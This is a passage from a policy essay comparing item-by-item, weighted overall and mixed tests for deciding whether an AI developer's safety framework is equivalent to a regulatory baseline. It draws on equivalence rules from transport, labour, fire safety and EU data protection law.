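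But sometimes a developer can't do better on one requirement without doing worse on another. Suppose a baseline requires outside evaluators to have direct access to a model's weights, and a developer keeps its most dangerous model on isolated hardware that only four employees can use. The evaluators can question the model but can't examine its weights. This may be a sensible choice if theft is the greater danger. Under an item-by-item test, the official would still have to reject the framework unless they found that questioning the model served the purpose of evaluation as well as direct access would, and an honest official might conclude that it didn't.

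Applicants for American space launch licences face a particularly strict version of the test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equivalent level of safety*, they must meet each requirement or prove "clearly and convincingly" that an alternative is equally safe, and they can't use alternatives for some core safety criteria. That burden of proof makes sense when wrongly accepting an alternative could kill people, but some safe alternatives will fail for lack of evidence. AI developers would often lack that evidence because they can't point to millions of hours of safe operation.

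Long lists make false rejections more common, because each additional row is another chance for the official to underrate a good safeguard. The consequences could be severe under ARI's blueprint, which would halt further development or deployment while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. A legislature can reduce false rejections by keeping only important rows, or by grouping closely related ones and allowing trade-offs within each group. If it keeps a strict test for every row, the regulator will sometimes refuse a framework that would have protected the public better.

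## Testing protection as a whole

An overall test makes the weighted sum from the previous section the condition for approval. With a weight w(i) for each of n respects, the framework passes if

w(1)[f(1) − b(1)] + … + w(n)[f(n) − b(n)] ≥ 0

As before, f(i) is the framework's level of protection and b(i) is the baseline's. The weights determine how much of a gain in one area makes up for a loss in another. If incident reporting has twice the weight of testing, a developer needs two extra points of testing to make up for one lost point of reporting.

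### How the weights decide the result

The invented developer's result depends on how much the official thinks its slow incident reports matter.

| Respect | Score | Equal weights | Double weight on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Safeguards against misuse | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Security of model weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | -2 | -2 | -4 |
| Independent audit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
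| **Total** | | **+1 (pass)** | **-1 (fail)** |

If the other weights stay at 1 and reporting has weight w, the total is 3 − 2w, so the developer passes if w is at most 1.5. An official who thinks reporting matters 1.4 times as much as testing would approve the framework, and one who thinks it matters 1.6 times as much would refuse it, though few people could defend choosing one of these weights over the other.

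Any framework with at least one positive and one negative score has the same problem, because it passes under some weights and fails under others. A framework that passes an item-by-item test avoids this problem, so that test is equivalent to an overall test that a framework must pass under every set of non-negative weights.

An official who is unsure of the weights can try a range of them and approve the framework only if it passes with all of them. The hypothetical developer passes if the plausible weights for reporting run from 0.5 to 1.4, but not if they run from 1 to 2. Widening the range brings the test closer to an item-by-item one.

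The scores also contain hidden weights. Somebody chose to score a 12-day delay as −2, and a score of −1 would have had the same effect as halving the weight on reporting. An official who wants to avoid choosing the result has to fix both the scale and the weights before reading the framework.

### Adding scores or estimating risk

An official could estimate the total expected harm under each set of rules instead of adding scores. Suppose that under the baseline, the developer's models would cause two serious incidents a year, each doing $50 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. The developer's better testing prevents a quarter of them, which leaves 1.5 a year. But its late reports let the same failure happen at other companies, which adds $10 million to the damage from each incident. The total is then 1.5 × $60 million = $90 million, so the framework passes. If late reports added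 $20 million per incident, the total would be $105 million and the framework would fail.

This method needs no weights because it measures everything in dollars, although the official still has to put a value on deaths and injuries. It needs much more data on how often incidents happen, how much damage they do, how many of them the extra testing prevents and how much harm a delay causes. Incident records could provide the first two, but the other two require comparing developers with different rules, or one developer before and after its rules change.

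Adding scores takes less data, but the total only tracks risk if each weighted point stands for about the same reduction in harm. A total of +1 is a summary of several people's judgments, not a measurement. This matters when comparing overall tests in other fields, because only some of those fields had measured quantities to add up.

### The French rule for metros and trams

French law requires an overall test for urban metros and trams. STRMTG, the state agency that oversees their safety, began applying the test under a 2003 decree and calls it GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"). Railway engineers also call it GAMAB, from a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good". The current decree, from 2017, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones for passengers, staff and other people, taking into account what the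 industry has learned since.

STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains how to prove this. An applicant can follow recognised technical standards, compare its system with an existing one, analyse the risks directly, or combine these methods. For a comparison, the existing system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. It must also be similar to the applicant's, so a metro must be compared with another metro.

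The applicant can make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another, or with an operating measure such as extra maintenance. But the guide sets limits on these trade-offs:

- Technical regulations come first, and an applicant can depart from them only where they allow it.
- A lower risk of accidents to individuals, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian, can't make up for a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires.
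- The applicant can't take credit for the road deaths it prevents by getting people out of their cars.

STRMTG justifies the second limit by the severity of collective accidents and the public's strong reaction to them. An AI regulator could adopt a similar limit, so that a developer could not offset a higher risk of biological attacks by preventing many small frauds.

The limit on counting road deaths is more surprising, since those lives matter as much as any others. STRMTG's reason is that counting them would make future transport systems less safe. A tram could be much less safe than existing trams and still be safer than driving. An AI developer might similarly argue that its model draws users away from a competitor's more dangerous one. This could be true, but if officials accepted the argument, every developer with a more dangerous rival could lower its own standards.

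STRMTG also considers a purely numerical proof unsuitable for a whole transport system, which involves too many factors, though it accepts one for a single function. Its sample table for applicants has a row for each safety function, such as whether a train's doors detect an obstacle. An applicant also can't prove that a system is safe just by proving that each part is, since the parts have to work together. So the French test, despite its name, consists of a detailed comparison followed by a judgment about the whole, which isn't reached by adding up scores.

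### American vehicle exemptions

US vehicle law contains both kinds of test. Under the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, a manufacturer can apply for a temporary exemption from a safety standard on any of four grounds. One is for a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires. Another is for a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of vehicles without an exemption. (The remaining two concern economic hardship and low-emission vehicles.)

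For overall safety, the statute requires only a detailed analysis, but a manufacturer that relies on a new safety feature also has to submit a record of its research and testing. An exemption on either ground lasts at most two years and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months. It must also be consistent with the public interest, and the government has to publish its reasons.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, applied on the overall ground in August 2025. Its vehicle has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so it couldn't comply with parts of eight standards, including those on brakes and rear visibility. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked the company for more information about the vehicle's design, automated driving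 system and operations. The agency then invited public comments. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years from 31 July 2026.

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceed the equivalent requirements for an ordinary vehicle (Carrier Management, 2026). If he is right, the decision involved few trade-offs. A car without a brake pedal can still stop as quickly as one with a pedal, so it could also have passed that item in an item-by-item test based on each requirement's purpose.

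More importantly, the decision left out how well the system drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA's acknowledgement that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces a human driver. The agency added that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. The standards were written on the assumption that a competent human is driving, so the comparison of "overall safety" did not cover the quality of the driving. An overall test of an AI framework would also miss any risk that the baseline doesn't mention.

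NHTSA dealt with part of this problem by attaching conditions. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists several. Zoox must make trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its vehicles off the road in bad weather, and report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. The agency can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

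Critics thought the evidence was too thin. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of transport unions, objected in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026) that the petition didn't adequately explain how passengers would get out after a system failure, or where and in what conditions the vehicle could drive safely. The federation has an interest in the outcome, because its members include transit workers. But Zoox's entire fleet of 105 vehicles was also recalled in the month of the approval, because their software might not detect heavy smoke.

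A less famous case shows how little evidence an overall test may require. In 2012 Congress ordered lap and shoulder belts for every seat on motorcoaches. NHTSA had proposed to allow lap belts alone on seats that face sideways, and when it wrote the stricter rule, it said it would be receptive to exemption requests. NHTSA's *Grant of Petitions for Renewal of Temporary Exemptions From Shoulder Belt Requirement* (2025) renewed exemptions for 13 companies that build coaches for touring entertainers, and found that these coaches were at least as safe overall as coaches with both belts.

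The companies offered no compensating safety feature. They mostly repeated NHTSA's earlier statements, including its view that a shoulder belt has limited value on such a seat. Shoulder belts might cause serious neck injury in a frontal crash, but NHTSA described this danger as theoretical. All six public comments supported the companies, and five came from the companies or an affiliate.

In the formula, NHTSA gave the missing shoulder belts a weight close to zero. It may well have been right, and the stakes were small because manufacturers build fewer than 100 of these coaches a year. But Congress had required the belts, and the agency waived them under a test of overall safety without data showing that they were useless. A legislature that cares about a particular protection should make clear that officials can't trade it away or give it no weight.

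### Australia's "better off overall" test

Australia uses an overall test for pay and working conditions. Documents called awards set minimum terms for each industry. An employer can replace an award with its own agreement if the Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal, finds that employees would be better off overall. An agreement can therefore be worse than the award on some terms.

An agreement between the supermarket chain Coles and a union raised basic hourly pay but cut the extra pay for nights and weekends, according to Green Left's *Coles worker wins case in Fair Work Commission* (2016). Duncan Hart, a student working part-time at a Coles in Brisbane, appealed against its approval. On 31 May 2016, a Full Bench of the Commission decided that the agreement had failed the test, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *The Coles Agreement decision and what it means for enterprise bargaining*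 (2016).

The central issue was whose gains and losses the Commission could pool. Brooke explains in *Are your employees better off overall* that the Commission had to be satisfied that each employee covered by the award, and each prospective one, would be better off. To see why this matters, suppose an award pays $20 an hour on weekdays and $40 on Sundays, while the agreement pays $22 and $33.

| Weekly hours | Pay under the award | Pay under the agreement | Difference |
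|---|---|---|---|
| 30 on weekdays | $600 | $660 | +$60 |
| 30 on weekdays, 5 on Sunday | $800 | $825 | +$25 |
| 10 on Sunday | $400 | $330 | -$70 |

The employee in the middle row loses money on Sundays but gains more during the week, and an overall test allows that trade-off. If the company had nine employees like the one in the first row and one like the one in the last, its staff would gain $470 a week in total. The agreement would still fail because the Sunday worker would be worse off, and the Commission could offset that worker's loss only with gains from other terms of the same worker's contract.

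Hart (2016) writes in *Coles rebuffs Fair Work call for penalty rates* that the Commission also rejected the argument that rarely used entitlements, such as leave for giving blood, made up for lost pay. Hart was describing his own victory, but the reasoning is sound and applies to safety frameworks. A promise to halt development in circumstances that will almost never arise shouldn't earn enough points to make up for weak day-to-day security.

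According to Hart, the Commission offered Coles the option of a reconciliation clause to compensate employees who would otherwise lose money. This would have let Coles keep its simpler pay structure for everybody else. An AI regulator could similarly approve a framework on condition that the developer makes up for the specific harm its trade-off causes.

The decision created difficulties for other employers that pay one higher rate instead of separate weekend and night rates. The Fair Work Commission referred several such agreements to another Full Bench to settle how the test should apply. Parliament then amended the Fair Work Act in 2022 to require the Commission to make a "global assessment" that considers the more and less beneficial terms together. The Act still protects each employee, but it now refers to reasonably foreseeable employees instead of every prospective employee.

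The amendment makes it harder to defeat an agreement by citing a hypothetical employee with an improbable schedule. It probably wouldn't have saved the Coles agreement, since a supermarket can be expected to employ people who work mainly at weekends. "Global" in the Australian law means weighing the terms of employment together, and an employer still can't offset one worker's loss with another's raise.

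### The case for judging the whole

The best argument for an overall test is that nobody knows what the safest way to develop AI will be in a few years. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, uses a version of this argument to support the FRONTIER Act. He argues that technical standards written into a statute would at best end up with the wrong numbers and at worst stop applying. The AI model might become the wrong thing to regulate, because much of the risk could come from how customers adapt and use it. The bill instead has licensed outside verifiers judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are adequate.

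The bill King criticizes, for example, defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used in training, and officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing, the law would not cover it. King therefore wants officials to be able to move the threshold in both directions, and would prefer that they also be able to use tests of what a model can do.

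King's argument only partly supports an overall equivalence test. The bill's standard weighs a model's benefits against its remaining risk instead of comparing a framework with a baseline. Keeping technical details out of a statute also doesn't require allowing trade-offs between requirements. An agency could set separate requirements and update them every year, as the bill also provides. King does show that somebody has to be able to change the standard quickly, and an overall test is one way to allow that.

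Old requirements can also make no sense for a new design. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued in the Zoox case that rules on steering wheels, pedals and mirrors reflect the assumption of a human driver rather than an objective definition of safety. Two decades earlier, NHTSA had used the overall ground for a simpler change, letting motorcycle manufacturers put the rear brake control on the left handlebar although the standard required a right-foot pedal (Federal Register, 2004).

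An item-by-item test that looks at purposes can handle many of these cases, but not a conflict between two purposes, such as keeping a dangerous model on isolated hardware and giving outside evaluators direct access to its weights. Under an overall test, the official could decide that the reduced risk of theft outweighs the lost access, and approve the framework. The clearest advantage of the overall test is that it avoids false rejections that the developer could not have prevented.

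An overall test also lets a developer spend money where it prevents the most harm. Suppose a requirement costs $5 million a year and reduces risk very little, while the same money would pay for a much better team to attack the model and find its weaknesses. An item-by-item test forces the developer to pay for the requirement first. Under an overall test, it can hire the team instead if it can show that the exchange is worthwhile.

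The last advantage is less box-ticking, though the evidence for it is weaker. King compares a compliance audit to a professor who glances at an essay to see that it is complete and on topic. Judging the quality of its arguments takes much longer. Officials who test each requirement separately can easily settle for a superficial check, but an overall test doesn't guarantee careful reading either. In its decision on motorcoach seat belts, NHTSA considered overall safety but relied largely on statements it had made years earlier.

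### Choosing the weights

Someone has to set the weights, and each way of doing so has drawbacks. A legislature could write them into law. Decisions would then be predictable, but the law would lock in the legislature's current view of the risks and lose much of the flexibility that King values. If officials choose the weights separately for each application, they can adapt to new methods, but they can also adjust the weights so that a favoured company passes.

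The best compromise is probably for an agency to publish the weights in advance and revise them regularly. A developer that proposes its own weights will favour whatever it does well. Reasonable experts would still disagree about the agency's numbers. For example, one could defend giving safeguards half of the score instead of the quarter that Stelling and colleagues gave them.

The agency can make such disagreements easier to see by publishing the point at which its decision would change. For the invented developer, it could state that the framework passes unless incident reporting matters more than 1.5 times as much as testing. This would give other companies and the public a specific judgment to argue about, which they would not get from a bare finding that the developer's protection is "at least equal overall".

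Coles and its employees had an easier task because wages have natural weights. A dollar lost on Sunday is worth the same as a dollar gained on Monday, but nobody has established how many extra hours of testing are worth a day's delay in reporting an incident. A weighted sum also lets strength elsewhere offset a very weak point, although an attacker may target that point.

### When different people gain and lose

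The Coles decision suggests a way to limit trade-offs between people. An official can calculate a separate total for each group, using weights that reflect what protects that group, and require that no group is worse off than under the baseline.

Suppose the developer's testing and safeguards matter four times as much to people exposed to its own models as to people exposed to other companies' models, and the reverse is true of its incident reports. Weights of 1 and 0.25 then give the following totals.

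| Group | Testing | Safeguards | Reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed to this developer's models | +2 | +1 | -0.5 | +2.5 |
| People exposed to other companies' models | +0.5 | +0.25 | -2 | -1.25 |

The two totals add up to +1.25, so the framework would pass an overall test that pools everyone. But it would fail a test modelled on the Australian one, because the second group is worse off than under the baseline. The developer could fix this by reporting faster. More testing would fix it only if the testing were extraordinarily effective, because the second group benefits so little from it.

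The calculation is less useful for the worst risks. A tribunal can use rosters to identify the employees who lose money, but nobody can list the people who would die in an AI catastrophe. Many people also belong to both groups, and an engineered pandemic would threaten everyone, whichever company's model helped create it. A regulator could sensibly apply the group test to harms that fall on identifiable people, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, and treat catastrophes as a risk that everybody shares.

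### Evidence that the company controls

Developers know more about their models than officials do, and this is a bigger problem under an overall test because the company can choose which strengths to emphasise and the official may have no independent way to judge how large those strengths are. Zoox asked NHTSA to treat parts of its application as confidential, so the public had to comment on redacted documents.

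In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology examined a similar difficulty in OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law. Under that proposal, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on how it assesses severe risks, and decide what to redact. The yearly audit would check whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether its report was complete. Khan suggests a fixed list of what each report must contain, a confidential, unredacted copy for the regulator, and someone to settle disputes about what the public may see.

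These measures would help an official check the +2 for testing in the example, but the official still wouldn't learn how much that testing reduces the chance of a catastrophe, because the company may not know either. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, or even for assessing how much a model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

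### What officials have been able to count

The three countries' officials had very different amounts of data to work with.

| Case | What officials could count | What remained a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| French metros and trams | Accidents and near-accidents on similar systems | The safety of the system as a whole |
| Zoox robotaxis | Physical performance, such as stopping distance | How well the system replaces a driver |
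| Motorcoach belts | Very little about seats that face sideways | Almost everything |
| Coles | Pay rates and working hours | The value of rarely used leave |

Australia came closest to a true sum, because hours and pay rates give a total in dollars. French officials have useful accident records but still don't judge a whole system by numbers alone.

Frontier AI has nothing comparable to the Australian wage figures, and its records are much less extensive than those of the French railways. Laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act will gradually produce counts of incidents, and developers can measure how often attackers get past their safeguards. Officials could use these figures to estimate the harm from frequent, limited failures, but not how often a model would help to cause a catastrophe, because an event that has never happened has no rate to compare. They can learn something from small incidents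 if these have the same causes as large ones, but would have to argue in each case that they do.

Automated vehicles at least have an obvious reference point in the human driver. The BUILD 250 Act, a draft bill that Baker Donelson describes, would require manufacturers of automated commercial vehicles to make a documented case that each is at least as safe as a comparable vehicle with a human driver. An AI regulator could use an earlier model with a good record as its reference, as French officials do with existing trams. But AI companies often replace a model within two years, and a more capable successor can be dangerous in ways that the old model's record doesn't reveal.

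NHTSA responded to the missing data by starting small and collecting more. It wants to use Zoox's reports to help develop a national standard for automated driving, and the legal cap of 2,500 vehicles a year limits the damage if the approval was a mistake. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer with an unusual framework offer a model to a limited number of customers first. That would reveal a good deal about misuse, but it would protect less against theft of the weights, since a thief needs only one copy.

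## Combining fixed minimums with trade-offs

A mixed test allows trade-offs between some requirements but not others. A developer can pass despite a minor weakness, but good testing can't make up for, say, unprotected model weights. A legislature can limit trade-offs in three main ways, and the invented developer's result depends on which one it picks.

### Groups, fixed minimums and caps

An official can group the requirements by purpose and add up the scores within each group. The framework passes only if every group's total is at least zero. In the five-respect example, one group would be testing, safeguards and weight security, which all prevent harm, and the other would be incident reporting and the audit, which let outsiders see what the company is doing.

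| Group | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | +2 (testing), +1 (safeguards), 0 (weight security) | +3 |
| Outside visibility | -2 (incident reporting), 0 (audit) | -2 |

The developer fails because its strength in prevention doesn't count towards outside visibility. But the audit scores zero only if resident evaluators are worth exactly as much as a yearly auditor. If the official decides the evaluators are two points better, outside visibility rises to 0 and the framework passes. It would still fail an item-by-item test because its incident reports are still late.

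Whether this is a good result depends on what the evaluators may do with their knowledge. If they can warn the authorities about an incident themselves, they partly serve the purpose of a fast report. If a confidentiality agreement stops them, the outside world still waits 15 days, and the two points shouldn't offset the delay.

Another design combines an overall test with a short list of minimums that nothing can offset. If the overall test counts each requirement equally, the developer passes when the list contains only testing and model-weight security, but fails when it also contains incident reporting. The French rule for metros and trams works partly like this, because an applicant can't offset a higher risk of collective accidents with fewer accidents to individuals.

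A legislature can also cap how far a framework may fall below the baseline in any one respect. The developer's framework, with its total of +1, passes under a two-point cap but fails on reporting under a one-point cap. If the scale is linear, each point of reporting stands for six days, so a one-point cap would allow reports until day nine. A cap suits requirements where a small shortfall is tolerable and a large one isn't. But a framework can be at the limit in several respects at once. With a one-point cap, it could be one point below the baseline in four respects and still pass if it scored +4 for testing.

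If the weights stay the same, any framework that passes the item-by-item test also passes all of these mixed tests, and any framework that passes one of them also passes the overall test. A mixed test therefore can't produce more false rejections than the item-by-item test or more false acceptances than the overall test. How much it improves on either depends on which minimums the legislature sets.

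### Scoring fire safety in hospitals

American hospitals have used a mixed test with numerical scores for more than four decades. In the 1960s, Congress required hospitals and nursing homes that received money from Medicare and Medicaid to follow the National Fire Protection Association's (NFPA) Life Safety Code. According to NIST's *System for Fire Safety Evaluation of Health Care Facilities*, a history by the engineer Harold Nelson, most if not all of the inspected facilities broke at least one requirement, and a significant number closed.

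The Code allowed equivalent solutions but gave no method for judging them. In 1975, the federal health department and the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, began a research programme that produced one. *A System for Fire Safety Evaluation of Health Care Facilities* (Nelson and Shibe, 1980) describes this method, the Fire Safety Evaluation System. The NFPA included it in the 1981 edition of the Code and moved it to a separate guide, NFPA 101A, in 1995. NIST (2024) lists a 2025 edition of the guide.

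An evaluator scores one fire zone at a time, often a whole floor, on 13 features. Scores range from −14 for a vertical opening through four or more floors to +10 for sprinklers throughout the zone. The evaluator then calculates four totals. Three of them measure how well the building contains a fire, helps people put it out, and lets patients move to safety. Each has to reach a minimum based on what a building that exactly follows the Code would score.

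The fourth total, general safety, includes all 13 features and has to equal or exceed a risk score for the zone. The evaluator gets the risk score by multiplying five factors: the patients' mobility, their number, the floor they are on, the ratio of patients to staff, and their age. In Nelson and Shibe's sample form for a large hospital, the calculation for a third-floor wing is

3.2 × 2.0 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 11.5

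The system halves this number for existing buildings, because the Code is more lenient with them, and the form rounds it to 6. The wing gets these results:

| Total | Score | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 6 | 8 | Fail |
| Extinguishment | -1 | 5 | Fail |
| Movement of people | 12 | 3 | Pass |
| General safety | 12 | 6 | Pass |

This wing would have passed a test of general safety alone with twice the required score. Nelson and Shibe explain that a single total can "completely disguise the absence of a critical element". Here, the wing's good escape routes make up for its poor ability to contain and put out a fire when the scores are added together.

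The main cause is a deficiency in a hazardous area, which scores −6 and counts towards both containment and extinguishment. Correcting it would raise containment to 12 and extinguishment to exactly 5, so the wing would pass. The hospital could instead leave the deficiency and install sprinklers throughout, which would raise containment to 16 and extinguishment to 9. Adding exits wouldn't make the wing pass, because exits don't count towards either failing total.

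This is how a group test should work. The hospital can choose among remedies, but each one has to address the problem. In another sample form, a nursing home passes because it has sprinklers everywhere, even though its wall and ceiling finishes are in the most flammable class on the form.

The system also has fixed minimums. Ten requirements, including evacuation plans and fire drills, are not scored, and extra sprinklers cannot make up for failing them. Some features earn points only if others are present. Fire-resistant corridor walls, for example, earn nothing if the rooms have no doors. An AI regulator could similarly give no credit for an elaborate incident response plan if nobody monitors the model for incidents.

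### Where the fire scores come from

Like AI regulators, the fire engineers didn't know the right weights. Seven of them separately filled in 216 scores each and explained any that differed sharply from the rest. The project staff averaged the scores and rounded them towards caution. A second group, which included regulators and representatives of hospitals and nursing homes, then revised the scores, often making them less generous.

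The experts then applied the scores to real and hypothetical buildings and judged whether those that passed were as safe as buildings that followed the Code. If a dangerous building passed, they could change the scores. This step would be particularly useful for an AI agency, which could test its scores on invented frameworks before it accepted any applications. Agreement among experts doesn't make the weights correct, but experts can more easily notice that a whole framework is unsafe than say whether testing deserves a weight of 1 or 1.5.

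Nelson and Shibe acknowledge that technical data and statistics only partly support the system, and that expert judgment fills the gaps. They warn that a passing score shows equivalence to the Code, not absolute safety. The system also has no basis for crediting completely new methods. That would be a serious limitation for AI developers, who are most likely to want an equivalence decision when they have invented something the baseline doesn't cover.

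The three totals are also not fully independent, because sprinklers count towards all of them, although only at half value for movement of people. A building can therefore depend heavily on sprinklers, which might fail. There is also no limit on how bad a single feature can be. For example, in the containment total, full sprinklers completely offset an opening through two or three floors.

NIST credits the hospital version with saving almost $1 billion up to 1995. One large hospital complex had expected to pay between $30 million and $60 million to follow the Code and paid less than $2 million for an equivalent solution. These figures are good evidence that flexibility can be valuable, but they don't show how many people died or were injured in buildings that passed by score. The same history says the system improved safety, but that claim comes from the man who led its development.

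### Pay and hours, but not job security

German labour courts compare terms in groups, without numerical scores. A collective agreement between a union and an employer sets binding minimum terms, and an individual contract normally prevails over it only where the contract is better for the employee. In *4 AZR 587/13* (2015), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) explained that judges compare sets of terms closely connected in subject, rather than each clause separately or the two documents as a whole.

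This approach compares pay and working hours together, for the same reason that the House of Lords compared Hayward's pay by the hour. In 1999, Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to add job security to the comparison. An employer had offered a guarantee against dismissal in return for worse terms on pay and hours than those in the collective agreement, and the court likened weighing these against each other to comparing apples with pears.

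The court's rule prevents an employee who expects to lose her job from individually agreeing to longer hours to keep it, even though that might be sensible. But without the rule, a judge would have to estimate how likely she was to lose the job, and how much job security is worth to her, before calling the contract better. Employers could also use job guarantees to escape collective agreements whenever jobs were scarce, which is when employees most need a minimum.

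For AI, this suggests grouping requirements only if they share a purpose and can reasonably be compared. The time a developer takes to notice an incident could be grouped with the time it takes to report it, much as the FAA combined door and slide times on the Boeing 787. Testing and incident reporting would stay in separate groups, like hours and job security.

The German approach also has the advantage that a contract's worse terms on one subject don't cancel its better terms on another. In a later dispute involving the same employee, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2018) reiterated that his employer's own collective agreements bound the employer directly, while the older Deutsche Telekom agreements named in his contract applied only where they were more favourable.

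A regulator could use groups to approve a framework in part in the same way. The invented developer could follow its own rules on prevention, where it scores +3, while the statutory baseline still applied to incident reporting and audits. The public would benefit from the developer's better testing without losing the 72-hour reports. This would probably be better than refusing the whole framework, as long as the groups don't depend on each other.

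### "Essentially equivalent" in EU data protection law

A company can send personal data outside the EU under approved corporate rules, but it doesn't need them if the European Commission has found the destination country's protection "adequate". In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained that his data wasn't safe from American intelligence agencies. The Commission had approved transfers under the Safe Harbour scheme, in which US companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles.

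The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) struck down that approval in *Schrems* (2015), often called *Schrems I*. The judgment interprets "adequate" as "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. A country may use different means from the EU's, but they must "prove, in practice, effective". The Court repeated this formula in its opinion on sharing air passengers' data with Canada, according to a case digest by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2021).

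On one reading of these cases, a country may choose its own means, but strengths elsewhere can't make up for a lack of redress, meaning access to an independent body and an effective remedy. Schrems I supports this reading fairly well. The CJEU held that a law that gives people no legal way to see, correct or erase their data fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection. A failure that serious can't be treated as a minor weakness and offset by a strength.

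The Court also invalidated the Safe Harbour decision without examining what the privacy principles required of companies. Stricter principles wouldn't have saved the decision, because the principles didn't bind US authorities and gave way to national security. But the case is an imperfect test of the reading, because the Court had no complete assessment to weigh. The formal reason for its ruling was that the Commission had never found that US law ensured adequate protection.

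Schrems I also deals with self-certification, which makes it especially relevant to a developer that writes its own safety rules. The Court accepted that a country may rely on such a system, but the system's reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a developer's promises would have little value unless someone outside the company could discover that it had broken them.

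The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, which gave Europeans an Ombudsperson to handle surveillance complaints. The CJEU's *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2020), known as Schrems II, invalidated that approval too. This case is a better test because Europeans now had some redress. According to Computer Weekly's *Schrems mass surveillance complaint knocked back another year or two*, the Court objected that people had no right of action before a body with sufficient guarantees, and that the Ombudsperson's independence was not assured and its decisions didn't bind the intelligence services.

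Redress therefore has to be effective, and a complaints office isn't enough. But the Court also found that US surveillance powers went beyond what was strictly necessary, so Privacy Shield had two serious defects. The judgment leaves it uncertain whether a country with excellent limits on surveillance but weak redress would fail, although the Court's insistence on access to an independent court suggests that it would.

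### The Latombe judgment and appeal

The United States responded with an executive order in October 2022 and a regulation that created the Data Protection Review Court, as described in eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. The Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, challenged it before the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice. He lost on 3 September 2025.

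Part of the ruling shows how different the means can be. EU law gives people a general right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, and Latombe argued that the framework lacked such a right. SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework* reports that the General Court accepted American rules for particular sectors, such as home loans and employment, as essentially equivalent.

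According to SCL, the General Court held that EU law doesn't require an independent authority to approve intelligence agencies' bulk data collection in advance, but does require a court to review it later. The Data Protection Review Court met this requirement. This makes redress even harder to trade away, because the same institution has to provide individual remedies and keep bulk surveillance in check, and both protections fail if it isn't independent.

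Skadden (2025) notes that the General Court gave significant weight to the Commission's assessment of US law. That is hard to reconcile with Schrems I, which calls for strict review and limits the Commission's discretion because so many people's rights are at stake. EU Law Analysis (2025) adds that the judges assessed the situation at the time the Commission adopted its decision, unlike in earlier case law. Schrems I states that courts must also take later circumstances into account.

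The timing matters because the American system has changed since 2023. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026) notes that the framework's oversight board lost three of its five members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. *Cos. Should Act Now After US Ruling Reopens EU Data Fight* (Pires Merouço, July 2026) describes a new threat to the framework from an American ruling that wasn't about privacy.

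Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, and Satish describes the appeal as still pending in February 2026. According to *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), he disputes the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges and argues that the court isn't a tribunal established by law. The General Court had answered that the legal form of the text creating a tribunal doesn't matter if it sufficiently guarantees the tribunal's independence. Latombe also wants bulk collection to require prior authorisation and objects to the US president's power to update the permitted objectives of that collection in secret.

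The argument about legal form affects how to write a fixed minimum. On the General Court's view, a country must provide redress but can do so through an unfamiliar institution, while on Latombe's view some of the institution's legal form is compulsory too. The General Court's approach would be a better model for AI, because a regulator mainly needs to know whether an outside reviewer can act against the company's wishes. But legal form can still matter, because review isn't independent if the company can easily abolish the reviewer.

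The reading is right that redress is a fixed minimum, but it is incomplete. CJEU case law also treats generalised access to the content of people's communications as a violation of the essence of the right to private life, so redress is not the only fixed minimum. Permission to use different means does not include permission to offset weaker protection in one respect with stronger protection in another, and none of the three judgments approves such a trade-off. EU data protection law is therefore good evidence that courts can enforce minimums that nothing can offset, but it gives little guidance on trade-offs among the remaining requirements.

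### Which AI requirements to fix

EU judges derive their minimums from fundamental rights. An AI safety baseline usually doesn't rank its requirements, so the legislature has to decide which ones nothing can offset. It has a good reason to make a requirement a fixed minimum if no other protection can do the same job, or if officials need it to find out whether the other protections work. Irreversible harm is another reason, because a regulator can't correct its mistake later.

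The legislature should also check that a competent developer can meet the minimum without weakening something more important. For instance, requiring direct outside access to model weights would conflict with keeping those weights on isolated hardware, so some sensible frameworks would fail, as they do under a requirement-by-requirement test.

| Respect | Case for fixing it | Possible minimum |
|---|---|---|
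| Testing before release | Strong, because developers can't choose suitable safeguards without knowing what a model can do | Adequate tests for every severe risk, by any sound method |
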